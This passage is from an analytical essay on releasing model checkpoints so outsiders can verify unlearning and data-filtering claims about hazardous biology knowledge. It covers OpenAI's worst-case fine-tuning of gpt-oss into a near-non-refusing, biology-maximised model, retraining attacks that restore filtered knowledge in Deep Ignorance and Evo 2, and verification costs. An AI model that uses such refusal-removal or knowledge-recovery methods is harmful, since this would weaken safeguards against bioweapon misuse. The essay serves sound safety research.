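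The bottom right cell covers a company whose private model could really help a novice make a biological weapon before unlearning, and scores near chance on WMDP afterward. Here the bracket is large. For the methods that Łucki, Deeb, Roger and Rosati tested, p is close to 1 against anyone able to retrain a model. On that evidence, the company would be right to keep the weights private despite the near-chance score.

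*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that open models trail closed ones by six to twelve months. If the same lag held for hazardous abilities, the case for withholding a particular model would weaken within about a year, which favours delaying its release over keeping it private permanently. But open models catch up only because other developers release theirs. If each developer compares its model only with the best one already released, small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

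Developers can estimate the worst-case risk of releasing a model's weights by assuming that all their safeguards will fail. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained a version of the model that almost never refused, then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

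The biology version scored one point higher than o3, then a leading closed OpenAI model, on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. On four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open model, with web browsing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach "High" capability, the level at which it would meaningfully help novices with known biological threats.

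Wallace and colleagues conclude that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already public. They probably overstated the difference, since they did not put the rival open models through the same training, but attackers' techniques have had time to improve since 2025. They also tested a near-final checkpoint instead of the released one, so outsiders cannot reproduce the numbers exactly.

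An unlearning developer could use the same approach to avoid this circularity, by testing the base model before unlearning as if it planned to publish that model. If the results are acceptable, it can publish the unlearned copy whether or not the unlearning worked.

### Untreated controls and deliberately dangerous versions

Verifiers need other models to compare against the unlearned one, and those models can be more dangerous to release. For a frontier model, the obvious comparison is the original model before unlearning, which the developer was trying not to publish.

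OpenAI kept its adversarially trained versions of gpt-oss private. Wallace and colleagues justify describing the training by saying that they give only high-level details, but they give no reason for withholding the weights. The likely reason is that the weights would give anyone for free what otherwise takes expertise and a large budget. Without them, outsiders can't check how thorough the attack was, and a half-hearted attack would have made gpt-oss look safer than it is. But gpt-oss itself is public, so anyone who trains a more dangerous version can refute the estimate of how dangerous it could become. Keeping the adversarially trained versions private therefore hinders verification fairly little in this case.

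The case for keeping a model private is weaker if the model has merely stopped refusing requests. Wallace and colleagues point out that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. The attacked models that Zloczower and colleagues withheld may be closer to this kind.

O'Brien and colleagues made the opposite choice about their control. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. Their strong filter discarded documents containing at least two terms from a list that a language model compiled from hazardous-biology papers. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in the final one. A weaker version used a small classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the final phase. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

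The filtered models scored at about chance on a version of the WMDP biology questions that asks the model to complete the answer without seeing the options, and they lost no measurable general ability. O'Brien and colleagues retrained them on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, and report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Filtering did not help when the prompt contained the hazardous information, because the models could still read a passage and answer from it. No combination of defences withstood retraining and such passages together.

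*Deep Ignorance* lists its released models, which include the unfiltered control, models filtered at different strengths, checkpoints from partway through training, and versions with extra safeguards, but no copies from the attack experiments. O'Brien and colleagues released them so that others could study what removing part of the training data does to a model and use the models as testbeds for unlearning. The marginal-risk test supports releasing the control, though they don't justify the release that way. They stopped training once a model reached 50% on the public WMDP biology questions, and did not try to match the best models of that size. Zephyr, which was already public, scores 64.4%.

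Other researchers soon used the control to challenge the result. For their October paper, Rosati and colleagues retrained the filtered and unfiltered checkpoints three times each, for 293 steps per run. They also tried forms of the weights that give the same outputs but respond differently to training.

| Model | Accuracy on the questions used for retraining | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
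| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, in an equivalent form | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, in a form chosen to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

In its new form, the filtered model learned the training questions as well as the unfiltered one. Rosati and colleagues call the tamper resistance simply an artefact of the form of the weights. Their held-out scores support a weaker claim, since the gap between the two models shrank from about 15 points to 6, and with only three runs each it is hard to tell whether the remaining gap is real. They also ran far fewer steps than O'Brien and colleagues, and they limit their conclusion to these runs. But the advantage of filtering looks smaller and more fragile than it did, and nobody could have found this without both checkpoints.

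### ESM3 and Evo 2

Developers have handled release differently for two biology models whose main purpose is closer to the hazard. EvolutionaryScale published the weights of only a 1.4-billion-parameter version of ESM3, its protein design model, in 2024, after filtering viruses and listed toxins out of the training data. It offered larger versions, of up to 98 billion parameters, through an API. The Arc Institute and its collaborators published the weights of Evo 2, a DNA model, after excluding from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus. They took the model's poor predictions about human viruses as a sign that the exclusion had worked.

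Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, retrained the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on some viruses and measured how well it predicted DNA sequences from related viruses it had not seen. After less than one hour of retraining on a single high-end chip, the model predicted sequences from an unseen species as well as it predicted harmless DNA of the kind in its original training data. It did much worse on viruses from an unseen genus, the next level up in biological classification. In one virus family, 1,000 steps of retraining closed only part of the gap, and in another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

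Wei and colleagues also measured how well Evo 2's predictions about mutations agreed with laboratory results, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means a perfect ranking. Retraining for about 29 chip-hours raised the score from 0.034 to 0.164. That is still weak agreement, but it approaches the score of ESM 2, an older public protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses. They also found that a simple statistical model could extract useful predictions from Evo 2's activations without retraining. The filtering had therefore removed less than the Evo 2 developers' own test suggested.

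This does not show that publishing Evo 2 was a mistake under the marginal-risk test, because ESM 2 already provided the recovered ability to judge mutations. A model that predicts viral DNA well also cannot necessarily design a working virus. Wei and colleagues did not test ESM3. Outsiders can run this kind of test only on its small public version, and are limited to what the API allows for the larger versions.

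Some researchers who build on Evo 2 are more cautious than its developers. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) has no public code or data. The researchers cite biosecurity as the reason and offer access on request, subject to review. Anyone can download Evo 2 itself, so withholding the code and data avoids only the risk these would add, which the researchers don't estimate in their statement.

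### Harmless stand-ins

A developer worried about leftover knowledge can test its unlearning method on harmless facts. Deeb and Roger did this with randomly generated names and birth years. Because no model could have seen these facts before, they first trained the model on them, then unlearned them and tried to recover them.

The developer can then publish every model in the experiment, including the attacked ones. The control takes little extra work, because the base model never saw the invented facts and can serve as the control. Random birthdays also avoid the leaks that Feng and colleagues found with invented authors, because knowing one person's birth year doesn't help predict another's, which Deeb and Roger checked.

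WMDP is only a partial stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Experts wrote its questions to track that knowledge without containing the most dangerous material, which is why O'Brien and colleagues call their target "biothreat proxy knowledge." They warn that the substitution may affect the results. Producing the WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous data might be harder to assemble, so attackers might find real knowledge harder to restore than the proxy, though nobody has measured this.

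Invented facts are less like real hazardous knowledge. A model learns them in a short, late round of training, while it learns real biology from many documents over a long period. Deeb and Roger caution that models may respond differently to unlearning in the two cases, so they also tested real historical dates. Birthdays are also isolated facts, whereas much of what makes a model hazardous is skill, such as working out why an experiment failed. These skills overlap with legitimate science that the developer wants the model to keep.

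Like published code, harmless stand-in facts such as birthdays let outsiders test the method but not the developer's own model. If a method fails to remove birthdays, outsiders have good reason to doubt that it removes knowledge about pathogens, but success would be little evidence about a particular unlearned frontier model.

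## Do trade secrets, private data and frontier scale rule out release?

Even if unlearning worked perfectly, a company might refuse to publish the treated model because it would be giving away its product. Unlearning is meant to remove one ability and leave the rest of the model alone, so an outsider who received the checkpoint to test the removal would also get everything else that customers pay for. The company could publish only the difference between the weights before and after treatment, but that is useless without the base model. Data filtering leaves no such difference to publish, because the company trains the whole model on the filtered text.

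Anthropic sells two products built on the same weights. According to their 2026 system card, Claude Fable 5 is on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5 went at first only to vetted partners who defend critical software. Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but these are not in the weights. If Anthropic published the weights so that outsiders could check Fable 5, it would also be publishing Mythos 5, and the outsiders would learn little about the extra safeguards.

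### What a rival would gain

Someone who downloaded the weights of a commercial model could offer the same service without paying to train it, or use the model as the starting point for a better one. They could also work out its size and design from the files. OpenAI has kept such details secret since GPT-4. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, reported that the company would not disclose the model's size, its training data or the number of chips used to train it. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told him the main reason was that "it is simply a competitive environment". He said safety would become a reason for secrecy later, as models grew more capable.

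Weights reveal much less about how a company trained the model. The newsletter article *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* notes that companies that publish weights typically keep the training data, code and methods private. Fortune (2025) reported that, before OpenAI released gpt-oss, the analyst Dylan Patel argued that the company had deliberately used only publicly known design components to avoid leaking its intellectual property. That is an outsider's inference, but it suggests how a company can publish a useful model without exposing the design of its flagship.

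Rivals can already copy part of a hosted model's ability by training their own model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. The Next Web reports that the White House has accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build its open model Kimi K3. But a company can block accounts it suspects of distillation, while it can't stop anyone from using weights it has published. Protecting trade secrets is therefore a strong reason to withhold a flagship model's weights, even though the protection is imperfect.

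### What the companies have said

OpenAI's stated reasons have changed over time. In a 2024 submission to a US government consultation, OpenAI said it had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it was unsure whether people could use the model for harm, such as writing phishing emails. In his 2023 explanation, Sutskever put competition first. Another Fortune article (2025) reported that OpenAI had also earlier justified not releasing open models by saying that Chinese firms would use its technology to improve their own. OpenAI then published gpt-oss in August 2025, but acknowledged in the model card that it cannot add protections or "revoke access" after a release.

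Commercial interest can favour publishing a weaker model as well as withholding a strong one. In October 2022, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, emailed the board to propose releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wrote that this would help discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. Willison (2026) quotes the email, which came to light in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*.

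Anthropic's fullest statement on open weights came from its CEO, Dario Amodei. In July 2026, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, and Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei replied that he had never wanted a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that open models may be riskier than closed ones because it is very hard to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them. He denied that he had ever aimed to protect Anthropic from competition. But he was explaining his view of a proposed ban, not why Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private. Any commercial motive for that is an inference, though an easy one to draw because Anthropic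 sells access to Claude.

Google publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models but not of its flagship Gemini models. Google's *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024) presented Gemma as part of a long commitment to open technology. In its submission to the government consultation, Google described openness as a spectrum. The Decoder noted that Gemma's licence at the time restricted how people could use the model. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, endorsed "a strong and secure open ecosystem" in July 2026 and pointed to more than 300 million Gemma downloads, according to Benzinga's *Demis Hassabis Backs Jensen Huang's AI Vision* (2026). He did not explain there why Gemini stays closed, so Google's reasons are the least clear of the three.

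These statements concern whole families of models and do not explain why a company withheld the particular checkpoint behind an unlearning or filtering result. That checkpoint may come from a research model the company never meant to sell.

### Private data and security

Language models memorise some of their training text, and people can sometimes get them to reproduce it. Someone with the weights can try as often as they like, without the filters and account checks of a hosted product. The reproduced text may include personal details, copyrighted work, or material the company licensed on terms that forbid passing it on. Anthropic states in its system card that the training data for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 included private datasets.

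Developers can reduce this risk before training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicate and near-duplicate passages, since models are more likely to memorise text they see repeatedly, and scrubbing sensitive personal information from all the training data. Such cleaning is never perfect, but the hosted product contains the same memorised text, and determined users may extract some of it. A company can try to extract private text from a checkpoint before deciding whether to publish it, and a bad result would be a reason to worry about the product too. Amodei did not mention memorised data in his statement, so it is a plausible but unstated reason in Anthropic's case.

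A company that has promised to guard its most capable weights against theft cannot sensibly publish them, but that promise follows from the decision to keep the weights private and does not justify it. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, for instance, requires the largest developers to publish how they secure their unreleased weights but leaves them free to release those weights. The justification has to be marginal risk, meaning the risk that release would add to what public models already pose. That is a strong reason to withhold Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself restricts, and a weak reason to withhold a small research model that contains less knowledge than public ones. Because publication is irreversible, a company may reasonably require more evidence before releasing a model near the frontier.

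### Models that are already open

Academics who unlearn a public model have no trade secret to protect in its weights, and their unlearned copy reveals little training data that the base model did not already expose. The main legal limit is the base model's licence. OpenAI publishes gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence with a usage policy, and tells users they may modify and redistribute it. Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 also use Apache 2.0, according to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. Meta's Llama still has its own licence, which allows people to share modified versions if they meet its conditions. The researchers who unlearned the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models described in earlier sections would have had to check those terms.

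Frontier companies that publish open models can test their safety techniques on those models. OpenAI has already released retrained versions of its open model gpt-oss, called gpt-oss-safeguard, which classify content according to a policy the user supplies. OpenAI says it trained them without additional biology or cybersecurity data, and it therefore concluded that its earlier worst-case estimates for gpt-oss still applied. OpenAI could likewise publish an unlearned version of gpt-oss beside the original, which would give outsiders both the treated model and its control.

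Google could do the same with Gemma, and Amazon now has an open-weight model too (UA.News, *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*). Anthropic offers Claude only as a hosted service, but it could apply the technique to another company's open model. In each case outsiders would be testing the company's own execution of the technique, which is more informative than testing an academic's reconstruction. They still would not be testing the flagship model. The models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic launched in November 2026 were all closed (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026).

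### Does a small replica represent a frontier model?

A company may object that a smaller open replica would not behave like its largest model. Several groups have measured how the effect of data filtering changes with model size, and their results depend partly on what they measured.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on public web text from which they had removed medical content. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous subjects because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. They then worked out how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For their largest model, it was about a thirtieth of the filtered model's computing when they removed whole documents,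 and about one seven-thousandth when they removed individual tokens. Both effects grew with model size.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found a similar trend for virology between 50 million and 5 billion parameters. Their method, GRAM, adds a removable group of neurons for each sensitive subject and mostly restricts learning about that subject to its group, so that deleting the group deletes the knowledge. GRAM matched data filtering at every size, and removing the subject left larger models further behind an unfiltered model. The researchers caution, however, that in absolute terms the larger models still knew more about the removed subject than the smaller ones. This matters because someone trying to misuse a model benefits from whatever it knows, even if an unfiltered version knows more.

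Retraining results are less reassuring in absolute terms. *DETER* (2026) experimented with medical knowledge in models of up to 1.03 billion parameters. At the largest size, a filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a short novel, to predict such text as well as the unfiltered model. A method that also trains the model against the subject raised this to 2.09 million tokens, still only 0.010% of the tokens in its original training. *DETER* cautions that its trends may not extend to hazardous abilities or larger models.

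Findings about data can also reverse with scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studied filters that remove low-quality text and found that, with enough computing power and a limited supply of data, a model can do best with no filter. The reversal was predictable from the size of the data pool, the size of the model and the length of training. The result doesn't directly apply to hazardous text, but it shows why a single small replica is weak evidence and replicas at several sizes are much better.

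Even results from a series of models must be extrapolated a long way to reach frontier scale. The largest model in these experiments has 5 billion parameters, about 1/150 as many as GLM-5, an open model with 744 billion, and companies such as OpenAI do not disclose the size of their flagships. The medical and virology results also mostly measure how well a model predicts text, which is an imperfect guide to whether it could help someone do harm. A company could fairly say that nobody has shown these trends continue to its scale.

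But the objection also applies to the company's own research. If experiments on small models are too poor a guide to a frontier model for outsiders to rely on, the company cannot use them to support claims about its product either. And if the company believes the trend breaks at the scale of its own models, only it has the models that could show this.

A replica also cannot reveal mistakes in how the company applied the method. Filtering depends on a classifier to decide which text is dangerous, and every classifier makes different errors. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of their training data to make the comparison more realistic, and found that GRAM isolated the sensitive subjects better than ordinary filtering. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), from researchers including members of Anthropic's fellowship programme, likewise found that a related method removed biology knowledge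 better than filtering when some labels were wrong. An outsider's replica can show how sensitive a method is to such errors, but not how many the company made.

### Anthropic's filtering experiment

Anthropic's work on removing weapons knowledge from training data shows where these reasons apply and where they run out. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, announced that filtering reduced a model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by "33% relative". The raw scores were 33.7% without filtering and 30.8% with it, on WMDP questions. The 33% is the share of the margin over chance (25%) that disappeared:

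(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

The drop is several times the stated uncertainty of 0.4 points, so it is probably real. But two thirds of the margin remained, and the margin was small to begin with. Zephyr-7B, by comparison, scored 64.4% on the biology questions alone. The tests differ, but the gap suggests that Anthropic's research model knew far less of this material than a commercial model would, so the result is hard to extend to commercial models.

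Chen and colleagues trained their models in pairs, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text, with the same number of examples in each. They compared six ways of identifying harmful documents. A classifier based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on test documents but was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they used a much smaller model that they had trained for the task. When they added the Sonnet-based classifier as a second stage, scores on the harmful questions rose slightly instead of falling. They suggest this happened because the real training documents differed from the test documents, which language models had written.

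The post describes the size only as "medium". It reports no significant drop in the models' other abilities at the chosen filter setting, and it leaves testing whether retraining restores the lost knowledge for future work. It does not mention releasing the models, classifier, data or code, and gives no reason for this. In RECLAIM's terms, it describes a Reimplement result.

An independent group could repeat the general method but not Anthropic's version of it. O'Brien and colleagues did something similar for *Deep Ignorance* with models that anyone can download, and O'Brien later called the results similar to Anthropic's. But some of Anthropic's test documents came from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that answers harmful questions and isn't available to ordinary customers, and the odd result with the second classifier depends on documents that only Anthropic has. Outsiders can now repeat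 some later work more closely. Rathi, who works at Anthropic, and Radford used public text and published their code, and Roland and colleagues, who worked with Anthropic, also published their code.

The table sets out what Anthropic could add to its 2025 post. The last column is inference throughout.

| What Anthropic could publish | What outsiders could then check | What Anthropic would give up |
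|---|---|---|
| The models' size and the share of text removed | Whether the result fits the trends that others have measured | Very little |
| The classifier | Which documents it catches and misses | Attackers might study it to evade similar classifiers that screen requests to Claude, or use it to find hazardous text |
| One filtered and one unfiltered model | Whether retraining restores the knowledge, with a proper control | Some design details and any private text the models memorised |
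| The training data | Nearly everything, including a full repeat of the experiment | A proprietary collection, perhaps with material it has no right to share, and the hazardous documents themselves |
| A current commercial model | What that model knows | The product |

Releasing the pair of models would bring the most benefit relative to its drawbacks. On the scores Chen and colleagues report, even the unfiltered model is a worse source of weapons knowledge than models already public, and Anthropic sells neither model today. If their design is too sensitive, Anthropic could repeat the experiment with a publicly known design and publish that pair instead, much as Patel believes OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

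Publishing a commercial model would not test this claim, because Chen and colleagues do not say that Anthropic used the filter to train one. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including classification, but does not specify there whether any of them targets weapons knowledge. If Anthropic did claim that filtering had kept such knowledge out of a Claude model, outsiders would also need an unfiltered model of the same size for comparison. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes training a second frontier model on different data as prohibitively expensive. GRAM might solve this, because a single training run gives both versions, and the complete model serves as the control for the model without its virology neurons. Amodei called this line of research a promising way to make open-weight models safer. However,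 Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model, and nobody has tested it at frontier scale.

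## What does releasing a checkpoint cost, and who pays when it is withheld?

Developers with no secret to protect or hazard to contain may still object that weights are large files and take work to publish. The cost of hosting is easy to calculate from the file size. Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number, so the file takes up two bytes per parameter.

| Parameters | Size of the weights | Compared with NeurIPS's 100 MB limit | On Zenodo | On Hugging Face, at $12 per TB per month |
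|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 140 times too large | Fits in one record | About $2 a year |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 1,400 times too large | Fits in one record with 90 GB of extra allowance | About $20 a year |
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 20,000 times too large | Needs about 40 ordinary records | About $290 a year |

NeurIPS (2026) accepts code and data for review as a single ZIP file of up to 100 MB, which would hold a model of only 50 million parameters. But authors may link to outside material if reviewers can browse it anonymously, so the limit makes release less convenient but doesn't prevent it.

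The research archive Zenodo allows 50 GB per record, and a user can spread another 150 GB across their records, according to its help page *Manage storage quota*. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models, allows more. According to its *Storage limits* page, free accounts get public storage on a "best-effort" basis and are asked to upload things that other people will find useful. A paid personal account includes up to 10 TB, enough for any model in the table, and the $12 rate applies to storage beyond that. No single file may exceed 500 GB, so a trillion-parameter model has to be split into several files.

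At these prices, the cost of storage can't explain why a research group withholds a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint. Even 160 such models, about as many as Choi and colleagues trained for their main comparison, would take up 2.2 TB and cost about $27 a month at the add-on rate.

### Publishing only the change

When the base model is public, the developer may need to publish only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a model whose original weights stay fixed. The most common kind, called LoRA, stores the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, the thin matrices are 4,096 × r and r × 4,096. With r = 16, they contain 131,072 numbers in total, 128 times fewer. Adapters for four such matrices in each of 32 layers would take about 34 MB, which fits in the NeurIPS ZIP file.

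O'Brien and colleagues trained one of the defences in *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breaking, using adapters at six of the model's layers. Circuit breaking trains a model to scramble its internal activations when it processes harmful text. Anyone with the base model could reconstruct the defended model from those adapters.

Releasing just the differences from the base model saves space only if the developer trained the defence as an adapter or changed few weights. Ordinary retraining changes nearly every weight, so the file of differences is about as large as the model. The developer also has to identify the exact version of the base model, because the same adapter on a slightly different base gives a different model.

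### What a verifier spends instead

If the developer withholds the checkpoint, anyone who wants to test the claim has to train a substitute. The cost of training one depends on whether the safety technique was applied to a finished model or built in from the start.

O'Brien and colleagues do not report the cost of their circuit-breaking defence, but they do report the computing time for one of their attacks on a finished model. Retraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 305 million tokens took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. A fine-tuned defence should take roughly as much computing time, though some take much more. O'Brien and colleagues left a defence called TAR out of their comparison partly because it was "computationally expensive and delicate", and partly because it had resisted retraining poorly and damaged the model's other abilities in earlier tests.

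Training from scratch costs hundreds of times as much. A common rule of thumb puts the computation at six operations per parameter per token. For one of the *Deep Ignorance* models this gives

6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations.

An H100, the chip that O'Brien and colleagues used for filtering, can do at most about 10¹⁵ such operations per second. If it averages 40% of that, one model takes about 15,800 chip-hours. This estimate is rough, and a less efficient setup could easily double it.

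Filtering the data adds to the cost. The filter itself needed little computation, but O'Brien and colleagues' whole filtering run occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, which is roughly a fifth of the estimated training time. The chips were probably idle for much of the run, since the first stage is a keyword search that runs on ordinary processors, but anyone who rents chips pays for idle time too.

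Suppose five independent verifiers each want to test a claim about a model of this size, and assume chips rent for $3 an hour. To test the filtered model, each verifier also needs an unfiltered control, so each filters the data once and trains two models.

| | Defence fine-tuned onto a public model | Filtered model trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's hosting bill if it releases the models | About $2 a year | About $4 a year for the filtered model and its control |
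| Training by one verifier if it does not | 34 chip-hours, about $100 | About 34,500 chip-hours, or $103,000 |
| Training by all five | 170 chip-hours, about $510 | About 172,000 chip-hours, or $517,000 |
| Relearning tests by all five, on the model and its control | 340 chip-hours, about $1,020 | 340 chip-hours, about $1,020 |

Verifiers pay for the tests in either case. Retraining the fine-tuned defence adds so little computing that the main expense is the time people spend getting someone else's method to work. For the filtered model, few outsiders would spend $103,000 to check one paper, so in practice nobody would test it and readers would have to take the claim on trust. Outsiders are even less able to retrain a commercial model, given that Anthropic itself regards a second frontier training run as prohibitively expensive.

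If five verifiers each need rebuilt models, the first could publish its own for the others to attack, which would cut the total rebuilding cost by four fifths. Five separate rebuilds would also show how reliably the method works, which repeated tests of one checkpoint cannot. The developer could still blame a bad result on flaws in the rebuilt models.

Some evidence from psychology suggests that results are much harder to reproduce from an earlier stage of the work. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams that tried to reproduce articles from a leading journal. When teams started from an article's final dataset, 58.2% of articles reproduced fully. When they started from the raw data, 28.4% did, because the teams had to reconstruct the cleaning and exclusions that came before the analysis. A verifier who retrains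 a model faces a similar problem, with more steps to reconstruct and a larger computing bill.

### Work that file size does not measure

Uploading a checkpoint takes an afternoon, but preparing it for other people to use takes longer. NeurIPS expects authors who release a model to document it in a structured template and attach a licence that covers intended uses and limits. If the model carries a high risk of misuse, they should add safeguards such as a code of conduct that users must accept. NeurIPS also tells authors to make sure they know the relevant law, and suggests law school clinics for help with intellectual property. Almost none of this work depends on the model's size, so for a student with one 7-billion-parameter checkpoint, it is probably a far greater burden than storing the file.

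The work required for a safety review varies more. An unlearned copy of a public model needs little beyond the marginal-risk comparison, whereas OpenAI trained versions of gpt-oss to be dangerous and commissioned outside tests before releasing the model. A company that has already done such a review for its own purposes would need little extra work to publish, but one that never intended to release the model would have to do the whole review.

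After a checkpoint is released, users ask why their scores differ from the paper's, and someone has to find out whether the cause is the checkpoint, the paper or the user's setup. Gated release adds the work of handling access requests, though hosting sites can reduce it. For example, the WMDP collection of hazardous-biology papers is available through Hugging Face to people who register for access.

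Very large models also need expensive hardware. An H200 GPU has 141 GB of memory, so it takes at least 15 of them just to hold the weights of a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits each, and retraining the model takes several times as much memory. Users can save memory by storing each weight in four bits, but the rounding produces a slightly different model from the one the developer measured. Publishing the weights of a model this large therefore mostly helps companies and well-funded institutes. A 7-billion-parameter model fits on one GPU, as do most of the unlearned models in academic papers.

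### Agents that reproduce papers

If software could rebuild models cheaply, verifiers would need the original checkpoints less. Hugging Face and AlphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing preprints, tried this on a large scale from 15 July to 2 August 2026. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) invited volunteers to use coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, to reproduce papers from the 2026 ICML conference. It offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 participants who asked, and Hugging Face had allocated all 750 credits by 17 July.

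Hugging Face instructed the agents to divide each paper into its main claims and test them one by one. An agent had to attempt a reproduction even if the authors had released no code, data or checkpoint. It could use a scaled-down "toy" experiment only when the real one was unavailable or infeasible, and had to label it as such. For each paper, volunteers had to publish a logbook of commands, results and failures, along with any checkpoints they had trained, which was more than many of the authors had released.

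An automated judge then read each logbook and gave a verdict on every claim. Hugging Face awarded two points for a full reproduction, two for a full refutation and one for a toy reproduction. This scoring didn't favor agreeing with the paper, but it gave participants a reason to pick claims that took few resources to test, because more demanding claims earned no extra points.

According to the content tracker Plushcap's summary of Abid's post for Hugging Face, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The judge verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim in 12% (266 papers). It found at least one refuted or contested claim in 23%. Independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers.

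Some of the problems the agents found were real. One was a flawed theorem about robustness, another was a training objective in the code that differed from the one in the paper's theory, and a third was an evaluation distorted by the filler tokens that pad texts to equal length. Some authors confirmed the findings and began corrections. Other supposed refutations turned out to be wrong when people checked them.

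Missing artifacts and small-scale tests accounted for many of the inconclusive cases. These causes overlap because a volunteer without the original checkpoint has to train one, and can afford only a small model on a small budget. At the assumed $3 per chip-hour, the $20 credit buys less than seven chip-hours, about a fifth of what was needed for the single retraining run that O'Brien and colleagues report.

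The automated verdicts should also be read with care. A commenter replying to ProCreations, the runner-up on the leaderboard, recounted the public records and found that one model, GLM-5.2, had judged every logbook. For 405 claims in 240 papers, it had verified the claim in one logbook and refuted it in another. In one case, a participant tested a corollary at a boundary value it explicitly covered and found that it failed, while another tested values inside the boundary and found that it held. The commenter concluded that a verdict applies to the logbook, not the paper. The top two participants had also submitted 363 and 352 logbooks in 19 days, about 19 a day each, which leaves little time for a person to check them. The recount is unofficial, but it is consistent with the conflicts that Abid reports.

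### What cheap replication can replace

Coding agents weaken the case for releasing weights when the claim is about a method. If a paper claims that an unlearning technique works on 7-billion-parameter models generally, twenty agents could rebuild it on several public models for a few thousand dollars. Agents can also check a theorem from the paper alone. *Replicating ML Papers with Agents* describes another test, in which a coding agent worked through four papers in twelve runs and matched all 158 targets it had derived from them. However, repeated runs divided the papers into targets differently and varied in how closely they matched the published numbers.

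Agents still depend on what authors disclose. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* (Iversen, Nasri and colleagues) describes an audit in which an AI agent compared 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. 87 of the papers had released code, but there were only 8 for which the agent could find the code behind every result it traced. It reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code or mismatches between paper and code. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of the findings and judged only 1.7% incorrect. An agent that rebuilds a defence from incomplete code has to guess the rest, and it may guess wrong without anyone noticing.

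In the challenge, Hugging Face let participants substitute a similar open model when the original model was not itself the paper's contribution, and counted the result as a full reproduction. That is reasonable for a paper about, say, a better way to organise agents, but a substitute can't test a claim that a particular model has lost its knowledge of hazardous biology.

In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, one participant, JIghomena, tested a paper about running language models on long texts by asking Claude Haiku 4.5 ten maths problems, twice each, and measuring whether the second attempt helped. The result has almost nothing to do with what the paper claimed, and JIghomena expected only toy credit for it. In a logbook for another paper, JIghomena defended this measure partly on the grounds that it needs no access to weights and no special hardware.

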